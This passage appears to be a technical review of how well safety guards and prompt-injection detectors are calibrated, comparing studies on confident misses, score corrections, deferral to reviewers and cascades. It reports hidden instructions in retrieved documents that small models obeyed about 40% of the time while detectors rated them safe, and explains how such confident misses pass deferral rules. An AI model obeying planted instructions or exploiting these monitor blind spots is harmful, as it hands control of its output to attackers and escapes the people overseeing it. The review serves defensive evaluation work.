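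A model can also still rank examples well when a shift in the data leaves its scores poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models that predict whether a guard's verdict is right. On datasets outside their training data, these models kept a high AUROC, but even the best calibrated of them had an ECE of 0.206.

### Whether the missed attacks worked

Biswas tested whether a main model would obey these attacks by giving the documents with hidden instructions to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and asking for a summary. The models had no other defence. They followed the hidden instruction in 41% and 43% of cases, and almost never behaved the same way with clean documents.

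The table gives results for the 7B model. The last column is the share of all injections that the detector missed and the model obeyed.

| Detector | Success rate of missed attacks | Success rate of caught attacks | Successful attacks that the detector missed | Missed and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 38% | 46% | 64% | 26% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 44% | 37% | 60% | 25% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 42% | 27% | 97% | 40% |

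The detectors missed most of the attacks that worked, so the misses weren't just disputes over labels. Biswas also concludes that the detectors were no better at catching working attacks than failed ones. The 95% intervals for the success rates of missed and caught attacks overlap, but they are wide. For Prompt Guard 2 (86M), they are 36% to 54% for missed attacks and 27% to 46% for caught ones, so the true rates could differ in either direction.

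The success rates might be lower for a current model instructed to distrust retrieved text. Many of the successful attacks also changed only the form of the answer. For example, instructions to replace words with emoji worked every time, which would annoy a pharmacy customer but might do no further harm. Still, these attacks show that someone who can write to the document library can control the assistant's output.

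### How much the severity figure proves

The severity figures are less alarming than they look, because a missed attack must score below the threshold t, so its severity always exceeds 1 − t. This lower bound is 0.972 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.979 for Prompt Guard 2 (22M) and 0.996 for Prompt Guard 2 (86M). The larger Prompt Guard 2's severity therefore had to fall between 0.996 and 1, however borderline its misses were.

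Biswas acknowledges this limit and checks how far below the thresholds the misses fell. Their average scores were 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the threshold. ProtectAI-v2's misses on direct injections averaged about 0.001 against a threshold of 0.028, which supports the claim that they weren't borderline. The evidence is much weaker for Prompt Guard 2 (86M) on task-overriding instructions, where the misses averaged about 0.002 against a threshold of 0.004.

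The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught in that test also had tiny scores. Its attack-only ECE was 0.997, so the average score across all attacks was about 0.003, and the 31% it caught must have averaged less than 0.01. Read as probabilities, those scores would mean the inputs were almost certainly safe, even though the system blocked them. A near-zero score from this detector therefore does little to distinguish a missed attack from a caught one.

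Severity was also near 0.99 in two earlier versions of the experiment that Biswas discarded as invalid. One scored the hidden instructions without any document around them. The other counted harmless requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, as attacks. Because severity is nearly the same for real attacks and harmless requests, it can't show by itself that a detector is dangerous. The miss rates and AUROC are better evidence. The low scores still matter to a system that sends doubtful cases for review, because these misses wouldn't look doubtful.

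The documents in the test were also unusually short. The median input was 19 tokens, about one sentence, and the longest was 206, so the detectors didn't miss instructions by cutting off the end of the input. But a retrieval prompt with several passages is much longer, and harmless text can itself lower ProtectAI-v2's score. The instruction always came last, so the test doesn't show whether its position matters.

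Results for individual types of attack are rough because there were only 30 examples of each. ProtectAI-v2 missed 27 of the 30 instructions to change language and 17 of the 30 instructions to encode the output. The 95% interval for the second miss rate, 57%, is about 39% to 73%.

### A second test of the same detectors

All of the document attacks came from BIPIA, so the results might not apply to other injections. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026), not the Liu who led the calibration audit, tested the same three encoders on BIPIA and on two simulations of AI agents using tools, AgentDojo (tasks such as banking and travel) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu also used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, but told it the user's request and asked whether the tool's output tried to make the assistant do something else.

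The table gives the share of injections caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Liu chose the thresholds using the same harmless inputs as the test, which favours the detectors.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |

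ProtectAI-v2 also fails outside BIPIA. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 30% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench. If the system stopped at every flag, ProtectAI-v2 would block 69% of the tasks in AgentDojo and 80% in τ-bench, with no attacker involved.

The results for Prompt Guard 2 are more favourable. Both versions missed most of the injections in BIPIA but caught more than half in each agent simulation. The smaller version did better than the larger one on BIPIA, the reverse of what Biswas found. Liu used many more injected inputs than Biswas, included code, and put instructions at the beginning and middle of documents as well as the end. Neither test is therefore enough to conclude that a bigger encoder catches more hidden instructions.

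The kind of instruction probably explains some of the difference between the benchmarks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* documentation limits the "malicious" label to text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped another label, for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, because it found the label too broad to be useful. Many AgentDojo attacks openly tell the model to ignore its instructions, but Meta may not have designed the detector to catch a sentence in an email that only asks for a reply in another language.

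Meta reports that the larger model caught 97.5% of the direct jailbreaks in its private benchmark at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the smaller one caught 88.7%. Those figures are compatible with the near-total failure on task-overriding instructions. But Meta describes the model as detecting prompt injections, so an operator could easily expect it to catch both kinds of attack.

The judge's results give more reason to doubt that a misplaced threshold was its only problem. With a threshold tuned to BIPIA, Liu's judge caught 1% of the instructions that change how a model answers, which Biswas calls task-overriding. The two judges had different prompts, so this doesn't show how re-tuning would have affected the original judge. Liu's prompt was about actions, which may not have included a change of language or encoding.

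Sheltron, a 68-million-parameter detector from 2026 trained on inputs to AI agents, caught 87% of these instructions in the same test. But it caught only 16% of the active attacks hidden in code and 20% of the injections in AgentDojo.

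## Correcting the scores after and during training

An operator who can read a guard's logits can correct its scores without retraining it. Liu and colleagues tried three such corrections on the nine guards in their calibration audit. Developers can also train a guard to give better scores, but this takes more resources.

### Three ways to rescale a score

Temperature scaling divides the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits by a constant T:

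score = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

This is the same T as in ShieldGemma's formula, so a value above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The operator picks the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability on a set of labelled examples.

Suppose a guard's logit gap is 4, which gives a score of 0.98. Temperature scaling with T = 5.9 lowers the score to 0.66. Both scores are above 0.5, so the verdict is still "unsafe". An operator who uses another threshold has to rescale it too. A threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.59, and leaving it at 0.90 would let this input through. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it can't help a guard that ranks attacks below harmless text.

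Contextual calibration corrects a guard's general lean towards one label. The operator runs the guard on a blank input, divides each label's probability by its probability on the blank, and rescales the results to sum to one. In odds, this comes to:

corrected odds of harm = odds of harm × p_blank(safe) / p_blank(unsafe)

Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 0.905 / 0.095, or about 9.5. This raises a harm score of 0.20 to 0.70. The method needs no labelled data, but it can reverse verdicts.

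Batch calibration replaces the blank with a batch of real inputs. If b is the guard's average output over the batch:

log p_corrected(label) = log p(label) − log b(label)

The operator then rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, as before. The correction treats any lean in the average as bias, even if the batch is mostly harmful or mostly harmless. If a guard correctly gives every prompt in a harmful batch a score of 0.9, the correction changes every score to 0.5.

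### Results for nine guards

Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, one of the smaller datasets, and applied that temperature to all the others. They used a single space as the blank input and each full test set as the batch. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over the seven prompt datasets. The second column shows the factor by which contextual calibration multiplies the odds of harm, calculated from each guard's output on a blank prompt.

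| Guard | Factor | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3.1 | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0.4 | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 1.1 | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 199 | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

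Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards, though never by more than 2.9 points, and made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction, any prompt that it originally gave more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe counts as unsafe. This lowered its ECE to 0.2% or less on the two datasets with only harmful prompts, but raised it from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are harmful.

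Llama Guard 2 shows the same pattern, although its average is better. Contextual calibration lowered its ECE from 30.3% to 14.8% on HarmBench's harmful prompts but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly harmless. So for a guard that leans towards "safe", contextual calibration would probably do worse on ordinary traffic than these averages suggest.

Batch calibration raised the average ECE of all six guards. Liu and colleagues suspect that the datasets' uneven shares of harmful prompts caused the increase, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Real traffic would cause the opposite problem from an all-harmful batch. If a guard's average score is 0.02 because nearly all prompts are harmless, the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 49, raising a harmless prompt's score from 0.03 to 0.60.

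On responses, temperature scaling lowered average ECE for eight of the nine guards, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Its scores were less extreme to begin with, so softening them probably made it underconfident. Contextual calibration made calibration worse for seven of the nine guards. Liu and colleagues think a blank input is a poor guide to a guard's bias when the real input is a whole exchange. No correction brought any guard's average ECE below 10%, on prompts or responses.

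### Familiar data and new data

Hu got much better results from temperature scaling. One temperature per model cut the ECE of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's fell from 0.198 to 0.035, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 0.125 to 0.038 at the temperature of 5.9 used in the example above.

The main difference is the data used to fit and test the temperature. Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks and, for each of 20 random splits, fitted the temperature on one half and tested it on the other. Both halves had nearly the same mix of sources and of harmful and harmless items. Liu and colleagues fitted on one dataset and tested on others, which is closer to what happens when a product's traffic changes.

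They also tried fitting the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuard's own training data. The figures below are ECE on WildGuard's test prompts.

| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

A hundred labelled examples from the right source, few enough for most operators to label by hand, helped far more than the whole of XSTest. But even the largest of these reductions was under a third, so familiar data can't fully explain Hu's results. Liu and colleagues capped the temperature at 5, and five of Hu's six models needed a higher one, so the cap may have limited the improvement for some guards. The two studies also cover different kinds of model, because Hu didn't rescale the four dedicated guards.

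After Hu's correction, Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118, and it still flagged 85% of harmless items because temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts. About half the items in the pool were harmful, so even the well-calibrated scores would overstate the probability of harm in ordinary traffic, where harmful items are rarer.

### Reasoning before the verdict

When a guard model reasons first, its conclusion is already in the text before the verdict word. If the reasoning ends by calling a prompt harmful, "unsafe" is almost the only word that can follow. The score then mostly measures whether the label matches the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right.

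*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a guard and tested it with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts and responses. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but with the false alarm rate limited to 1%, the guard caught 13.8% of harmful content with reasoning and 40.0% without it. On XSTest's responses, the reasoning guard caught 97.4% of harmful content at its default threshold, where its false alarm rate was 17.9%, but it caught no harmful content at the 1% limit.

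To find out when the model became confident, Chegini and colleagues cut its reasoning off after each token and made it give a label immediately. One harmless prompt's score rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the reasoning went on. The average score of all the harmless inputs that the model wrongly flagged rose in the same way. Some rise was inevitable because the average includes only inputs that ended up above 0.5, but the average came close to 1, which this selection didn't require.

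Suppose a guard scores 800 of 1,000 harmful prompts at almost exactly 1, along with 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. If the system blocks all 850, it catches 80% of the harmful prompts with a 5% false alarm rate. To cut that rate to 1%, the operator has to let 40 of the 50 harmless prompts through. If the tiny differences between the top scores are noise, about 640 of the 800 harmful prompts get through too, and the guard catches 16%. Temperature scaling would spread the scores out but keep them in the same noisy order.

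Real guards can be about this extreme. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard for text and images were zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content caught).

The paper's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives its verdict without generating any text first. It condenses the request, the response and any image into one list of numbers, compares that list with learned reference points for safe and harmful content, and turns the difference into a score. Its ECE was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. It was slightly better than the reasoning guard at judging responses (F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) and worse at judging requests (75.9 against 78.7). Each verdict took 68 milliseconds, compared with about ten seconds for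 the reasoning guard.

The two guards have different base models and training objectives, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na's earlier experiment with text guards comes closer to isolating it, because it trained the same base model with and without reasoning. Reasoning changed the guard's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs. That fits the idea that reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached and makes that verdict look more certain.

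Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, stated confidence caught nothing on several datasets when false alarms were limited to 1%. Hu found that models' ratings from 1 to 10 were better calibrated than their logit scores. Both findings can be true, because a ten-point scale can be accurate on average and still be too coarse for a strict limit. If 3% of harmless inputs get the top rating, no threshold on that scale can both catch attacks and keep false alarms to 1%.

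Reasoning doesn't always make scores worse overall. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, which had an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. It also better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. However, the ordinary version flagged nearly everything, which left a lot of room for improvement, and Hu didn't measure performance at a strict false-alarm limit. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept most of the benefits of each, although the operator then has to run the reasoning mode as well.

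### Scoring the text instead of the verdict

LLaDA-Guard, the guard that Lek and colleagues built, gets its score by reconstructing hidden parts of the text instead of predicting a single verdict word. It hides 15% of the tokens at a time and uses three random selections of tokens per label. The score depends on how much more likely the text is under one label than under the other:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

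score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

If a prompt has a log-likelihood of −120.0 under "unsafe" and −121.5 under "safe", then s is 1.5 and the score is 0.82.

The training has two parts. The first rewards the model when the correct label explains the text better than the wrong one. With only this part, the model could explain the text badly under both labels as long as the order was right, so the second part rewards it for reconstructing the text well under the correct label.

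LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE (0.0875) of the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues tested. The last column below leaves out PHTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Guard | Average ECE, seven benchmarks | Average ECE without PHTest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.0875 | 0.0770 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.0984 |
| WildGuard | 0.1091 | 0.0876 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1274 | 0.1370 |
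| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.1223 |

Half of LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard comes from PHTest, where WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of prompts and LLaDA-Guard 12%. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE of all 13 guards on only one benchmark, but its ECE never exceeded 0.160, while each of the other four guards in the table went above 0.23 at least once.

The gap to Qwen3Guard may partly reflect how the team ran that model. They used its strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, they measured an ECE of 0.288 for the smallest Qwen3Guard. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.045 and a much higher F1 score for the same model on the same dataset. The difference in ECE is far larger than any gap in the table, and the choice of mode probably explains some of it.

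It is also unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the scoring method. When Lek and colleagues had LLaDA-Guard predict a verdict word directly, its average F1 fell by about four points, but they didn't report ECE for this version. The model was trained for reconstruction, which puts the direct verdict at a disadvantage.

The method seems to make output verdicts depend less on surrounding text. The team attached the same 250 safe responses to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. The share labelled unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, because they use a separate template for judging responses. A separate template is a much simpler fix for this problem than a new kind of guard.

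### Penalising overconfidence

Pham and colleagues kept the usual design and changed the training loss. Their guard, UniGuard, starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard. They wrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Versions of a case that share a label should get the same verdict, so disagreement between them is a sign that the guard is unreliable on that case.

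For version i of a case, let cᵢ be the guard's confidence in its verdict, and rᵢ the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions with that label. The loss is the average over all versions of:

0.2 × max(0, cᵢ − rᵢ − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, rᵢ − cᵢ − 0.05)²

The first term penalises overconfidence and the second underconfidence, but neither applies within a margin of 0.05. Suppose the guard's confidence is 0.95 on an agent log, but it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.60 on the other versions. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.30², or 0.018, and would be 0.009 if the two numbers were swapped. Pham and colleagues doubled the weight on overconfidence because an operator can send a low-confidence verdict for review, whereas a confident mistake goes through without review.

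The researchers tested UniGuard on three benchmarks whose formats or written policies it hadn't seen in training, and compared the training loss with corrections applied afterwards. Thermometer, one of those corrections, uses a small extra model to predict a suitable temperature for each task.

| Method | ATBench (agent logs) | PolicyGuardBench (agent logs and a policy) | DynaBench (conversations and a policy) |
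|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration loss | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6% | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| Thermometer | 9.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| UniGuard's loss | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on familiar formats, transferred only moderately well, much as it did for Liu and colleagues. UniGuard's loss did best on all three benchmarks, but Thermometer came within about three points of it without changing the guard. Small differences in this table may not mean much, because some rows may come from separate training runs. Rescaling can't change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, so the temperature-scaled version should have the same F1 scores as the guard it was applied to, but its scores match neither those of the guard with the loss nor those of the guard without it.

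The loss improved the scores much more than the verdicts. UniGuard's F1 on the three benchmarks was 66.4, 64.8 and 74.9, and removing the loss changed each figure by about two points or less. On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard had almost the same average ECE as the model it started from, so the benefit was limited to unfamiliar formats.

### Which corrections have faced attacks

Only Liu and colleagues tested their corrections separately on jailbreaks. Contextual calibration lowered the six guards' average ECE on jailbreak prompts from 50.8% to 43.9%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 49.1%. This is weak evidence that contextual calibration works well against attacks, because every prompt in the test was an attack and anything that raised the "unsafe" scores would have helped. The Defensive version of Aegis-Guard tends to answer "unsafe" on a blank prompt, so the correction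 lowered its scores instead, and its ECE rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

On the responses to those jailbreaks, temperature scaling cut Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8% but raised MD-Judge's from 12.9% to 17.2%. The jailbreaks were a fixed set aimed at the main models, so these results don't cover an attacker who targets the guard.

Hu's pool included some adversarial prompts, but there are no separate results for them after scaling. ResponseGuard's calibration figures come from standard benchmarks, and UniGuard's tests changed the input format without adding an attacker. Lek and colleagues came a little closer to testing under attack by giving LLaDA-Guard harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections. It flagged none of them, while Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5% of those with three such words. But the test included no real injections, so a guard that never flags anything would also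 have scored perfectly.

Temperature scaling would make the confident misses that Biswas found look less confident. At T = 5.9, an attack that scored 0.001 would score 0.24, which is still "safe" at a threshold of 0.5 but no longer close to certain. Every harmless input that scored 0.001 would also move to 0.24, so the operator still couldn't use the score to tell the attack from the harmless inputs.

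## Sending uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model

Badly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful if a guard's wrong verdicts get lower scores than its right ones. The operator can then act automatically on high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to a person or a stronger model, a practice called deferral. People can review a social media post after it appears, but a chatbot user is waiting for an answer, so a chatbot will usually need the stronger model.

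### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate on that share:

coverage = automatic verdicts / all cases

selective risk = wrong automatic verdicts / automatic verdicts

Suppose the pharmacy's guard judges 1,000 prompts and gets 60 wrong. The operator sends the 200 least confident verdicts to a pharmacist, and these include 36 of the 60 mistakes. The guard's verdict stands for the other 800 prompts, so coverage is 80%. It is wrong on 24 of those, so selective risk is 3%, half the original error rate. A random 200 would have included only about 12 of the mistakes, leaving selective risk at about 6%.

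The reviewer also makes mistakes. If the pharmacist gets 5% of the 200 cases wrong, the whole system makes 34 errors per 1,000 prompts. Accuracy and AUROC describe only the model, so Kivlichan, Liu and Lin (2021) proposed measures of the combined performance when people can review only a limited number of cases, in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*.

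Hu measured selective risk for the six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*. The last column, calculated from Hu's figures, shows the percentage of each model's errors that fell in the half of cases it was least confident about. Deferring half the cases at random would catch 50% of the errors on average.

| Model | Error rate, all automatic | Selective risk, 80% coverage | Selective risk, 50% coverage | Errors in the deferred half |
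|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

Deferral helped every model, but OLMo-2-7B still got a quarter of its automatic verdicts wrong after deferring half the cases. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was almost the lowest of the six, so a low ECE doesn't mean that a model will be less confident when it is wrong. OLMo-2-7B's error rate stayed high partly because its confidence isn't comparable across benchmarks. When Hu deferred the least confident half of each benchmark separately, the error rate on the remaining cases fell to 19.3%. An operator with several kinds of traffic may therefore do better with a separate cutoff for each.

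Hu reports an average selective risk, across all levels of coverage, of 0.069 for WildGuard, 0.083 for Aegis, 0.094 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.174 for ShieldGemma. The mean for the general models was 0.140. WildGuard, Aegis and Llama Guard 3 should therefore suit deferral better than a typical general model, although WildGuard's and Aegis's training data overlapped with some of the test data.

Temperature scaling can't change any of these figures, because it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so the least confident half contains the same items. It pushes more verdicts below a fixed cutoff, but the operator could get the same result by raising the cutoff on the original scores.

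### Moving a cutoff to new inputs

A cutoff chosen on familiar data may defer far more or far fewer cases once the inputs change. Pham and colleagues tested this with UniGuard, the guard they trained with a penalty on overconfidence. They chose a confidence cutoff that kept coverage at 80% or more on their development data, then applied it to the three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. They did the same for a version trained without the penalty.

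| Benchmark | Coverage without penalty | Coverage with penalty | F1 on automatic verdicts without penalty | F1 on automatic verdicts with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

On ATBench, an operator who planned to review at most 200 of every 1,000 agent logs would get about 270 with the penalty and 660 without it, so the penalty made the workload much more predictable.

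It is less clear whether the penalty made deferral better at finding mistakes. The version without the penalty had higher F1 scores, but it decided only the easiest cases. On PolicyGuardBench, the version with the penalty deferred 22% of cases and gained only 2.4 points of F1 over deciding every case. Pham and colleagues didn't compare the two versions at equal coverage, which a fair comparison would require. Measuring coverage takes no labels, so an operator could set the workload by resetting the cutoff based on a day's traffic.

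### Learning when to escalate

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, replaced a single confidence score with a small trained model that predicts whether a moderator's verdict is right. This model uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderator's stated confidence, and two extra answers the moderator can give, for missing evidence and for an unclear policy. These extra answers also help route cases, since a senior reviewer can handle missing evidence, but an unclear policy needs rewriting.

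The moderators were general models, not dedicated guards. With GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's moderation dataset, the learned rule escalated 148 of about 900 verdicts. The best simple rule, which used the gap in probability between the two most likely answers, escalated 331. The learned rule also separated right verdicts from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.935 against 0.836.

On a set of short videos, the learned rule also helped GPT-4o mini, but it saved nothing over the simple rule for two open models, and its AUROC was lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.683 against 0.752). The method also needs labelled verdicts, about 3,500 for the text dataset and 800 for the videos. Training and test items came from the same dataset each time, so the experiment doesn't show how the rule would do on new traffic.

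Bachar and colleagues report that the learned rule cut GPT-4o mini's cost on the text dataset from $132 to $38, while trusting every verdict cost $127. These figures overstate the saving. If m is the cost of an undetected error and r the cost of a review, their formula is:

cost = m × (wrong verdicts trusted) + (r − m) × (wrong verdicts escalated) + r × (right verdicts escalated)

The formula counts the saving from each escalated error twice. Escalating a wrong verdict already removes its cost from the first term, and the second term then subtracts m again. Suppose 15 of 100 verdicts are wrong, each wrong verdict costs $1 (m), and each review costs $0.64 (r), the ratio that Bachar and colleagues used. A perfect rule would escalate only those 15 verdicts. The reviews would cost $9.60, but the formula would give a total cost of −$5.40.

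Judging from the reported escalation counts and F1 scores, the learned rule would cost roughly $120 and the simple rule well over $200 if each catch is counted once. The learned rule is still much cheaper than the simple one, but barely cheaper than having no review.

The reason is that reviews were expensive. A review pays for itself only if:

probability that the verdict is wrong > r / m

If the ratio of review cost to error cost is 0.64, almost two thirds of the escalated verdicts have to be wrong for escalation to be worthwhile. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a review, a 1% chance of error is enough. This rule requires a score that works as a probability, so temperature scaling can help an operator choose the cutoff.

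### Why confident misses get through

Biswas objects that deferral relies on the confidence scores that have failed, and predicts that "abstention helps least exactly where it is needed most". The three encoder detectors labelled the attacks they missed as safe with near-total confidence, so a rule that defers verdicts below 95% confidence would let these attacks through without review.

Cascades of guards have the same weakness when the first stage passes on only what looks suspicious. In Anthropic's two-stage system, for example, the accurate second classifier never checks an exchange that the lightweight first one has cleared.

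Biswas didn't measure selective risk, however, and deferral can still work when scores are near-certain. Hu's general-purpose models were also overconfident, yet deferring their least confident verdicts still removed a disproportionate share of errors. An operator can defer a fixed share of "safe" verdicts, starting with the highest harm scores, however small those scores are. This works if attacks score even slightly higher than harmless inputs.

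Biswas's AUROC figures for task-overriding instructions give a rough idea of when that would happen. Suppose the scores of attacks and harmless documents form two bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the cutoff so that 20% of harmless documents go to review. The share of attacks that would also go to review is:

| Detector | AUROC | Estimated share of attacks sent to review |
|---|---|---|
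| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.909 | 85% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.625 | 35% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 13% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the difference between the encoders and the judge is large. The objection is strong for the encoders, and selecting cases by ProtectAI-v2's scores would do worse than selecting them at random. The objection is much weaker for the judge, which ranked cases well even though its misses were just as confident.

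### Signals from outside the guard

If the guard's own ranking is poor, the operator needs another way to find its mistakes, such as a separate model that predicts them. *CorrectGuard*, from Microsoft, tested this approach on Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The predictor receives the input and the guard's verdict, but not its score, so it also works with commercial guards that return only a label. The researchers used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and harmless text, leaving out each dataset in turn and training the predictor on the others.

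The guards were right on 58% to 69% of inputs, averaged across datasets. The best predictors of whether a guard was right used GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples. They were correct in 76% to 84% of cases and caught 57% to 73% of the guard's wrong verdicts.

There are only two labels, so predicting that a "safe" verdict is wrong is the same as labelling the input unsafe. GPT-5.4 was in effect a second, stronger guard on every input. The reported gains are relative to trusting every verdict, so they don't show that predicting errors works better than asking GPT-5.4 to classify the inputs directly.

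Smaller predictors were cheaper and also gave scores. Their best ECE on unseen datasets was 0.206, so an operator shouldn't read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the verdict is right, or average the scores to estimate a guard's accuracy. The same predictor had an AUROC of 0.781, good enough to choose which verdicts to review first. With the best predictor for each guard, the system could decide 24% to 36% of cases automatically at a selective risk of 10%, or 38% to 52% at a risk of 15%.

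The researchers found those operating points using the test labels. An operator would need labelled examples from their own traffic to find the cutoff for a 10% risk, and that cutoff could be wrong again after the next shift. The predictors also don't help on every dataset. For Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 methods did better than trusting the guard on 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was LLMail-Inject, a collection of emails with hidden instructions, which are similar to the attacks that Biswas's detectors missed.

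**Disagreement between guards** could also signal which cases to defer. In *Jagged Judges*, it helped predict which verdicts would change under pressure, but none of the studies cited here tested it as a rule for deferral. Hu tested a related signal, agreement among five answers from the same model, which was generally worse than the logits at ranking errors.

Disagreement can't reveal an attack that every guard misses. Biswas's three encoders missed 69.3%, 69.3% and 96.7% of task-overriding instructions. If their misses were independent, all three would miss 46% of these attacks together. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, they would miss 69% together. Because all three did badly on the same kind of attack, an operator who relied on disagreement would want guards that work in different ways.

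A system with retrieval could also **compare verdicts with and without the retrieved text** and defer when they differ. She et al. measured how often the verdicts differ, but the studies cited here didn't test this as a deferral rule. With Llama Guard 4, the rule would defer about a quarter of harmful queries, including all those the guard catches without the documents but misses with them. It would also defer harmless queries whose verdicts flip, which would add to the workload.

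This comparison requires a second run of the guard and can't catch a harmful query that the guard labels safe both times. It also does little against indirect injection. If a customer asks the pharmacy an innocent question and the guard overlooks an instruction hidden in a leaflet, both verdicts will be "safe".

**Random audits** don't depend on the guard's confidence scores, because every "safe" verdict has the same chance of review. They catch few attacks, but they can show that a guard has started to miss more. They need many reviews when harm is rare. If 0.4% of "safe" verdicts are wrong, as in the earlier example with 1% harmful traffic, a reviewer has to check about 750 "safe" verdicts for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

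None of the studies cited here audited a guard in use. The nearest evidence comes from *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a monitor for intent classification, the task of sorting requests by what the user wants. The monitor obtained labels for 5% of traffic. When a 2.5% shift turned some confident right answers into errors, the monitor detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

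### What a statistical certificate promises

An operator with enough labelled examples can also put a formal limit on selective risk, the share of automatic verdicts that are wrong. For example, the operator might certify with 95% confidence that this share is at most 10%. This means the procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying a system that exceeds the limit.

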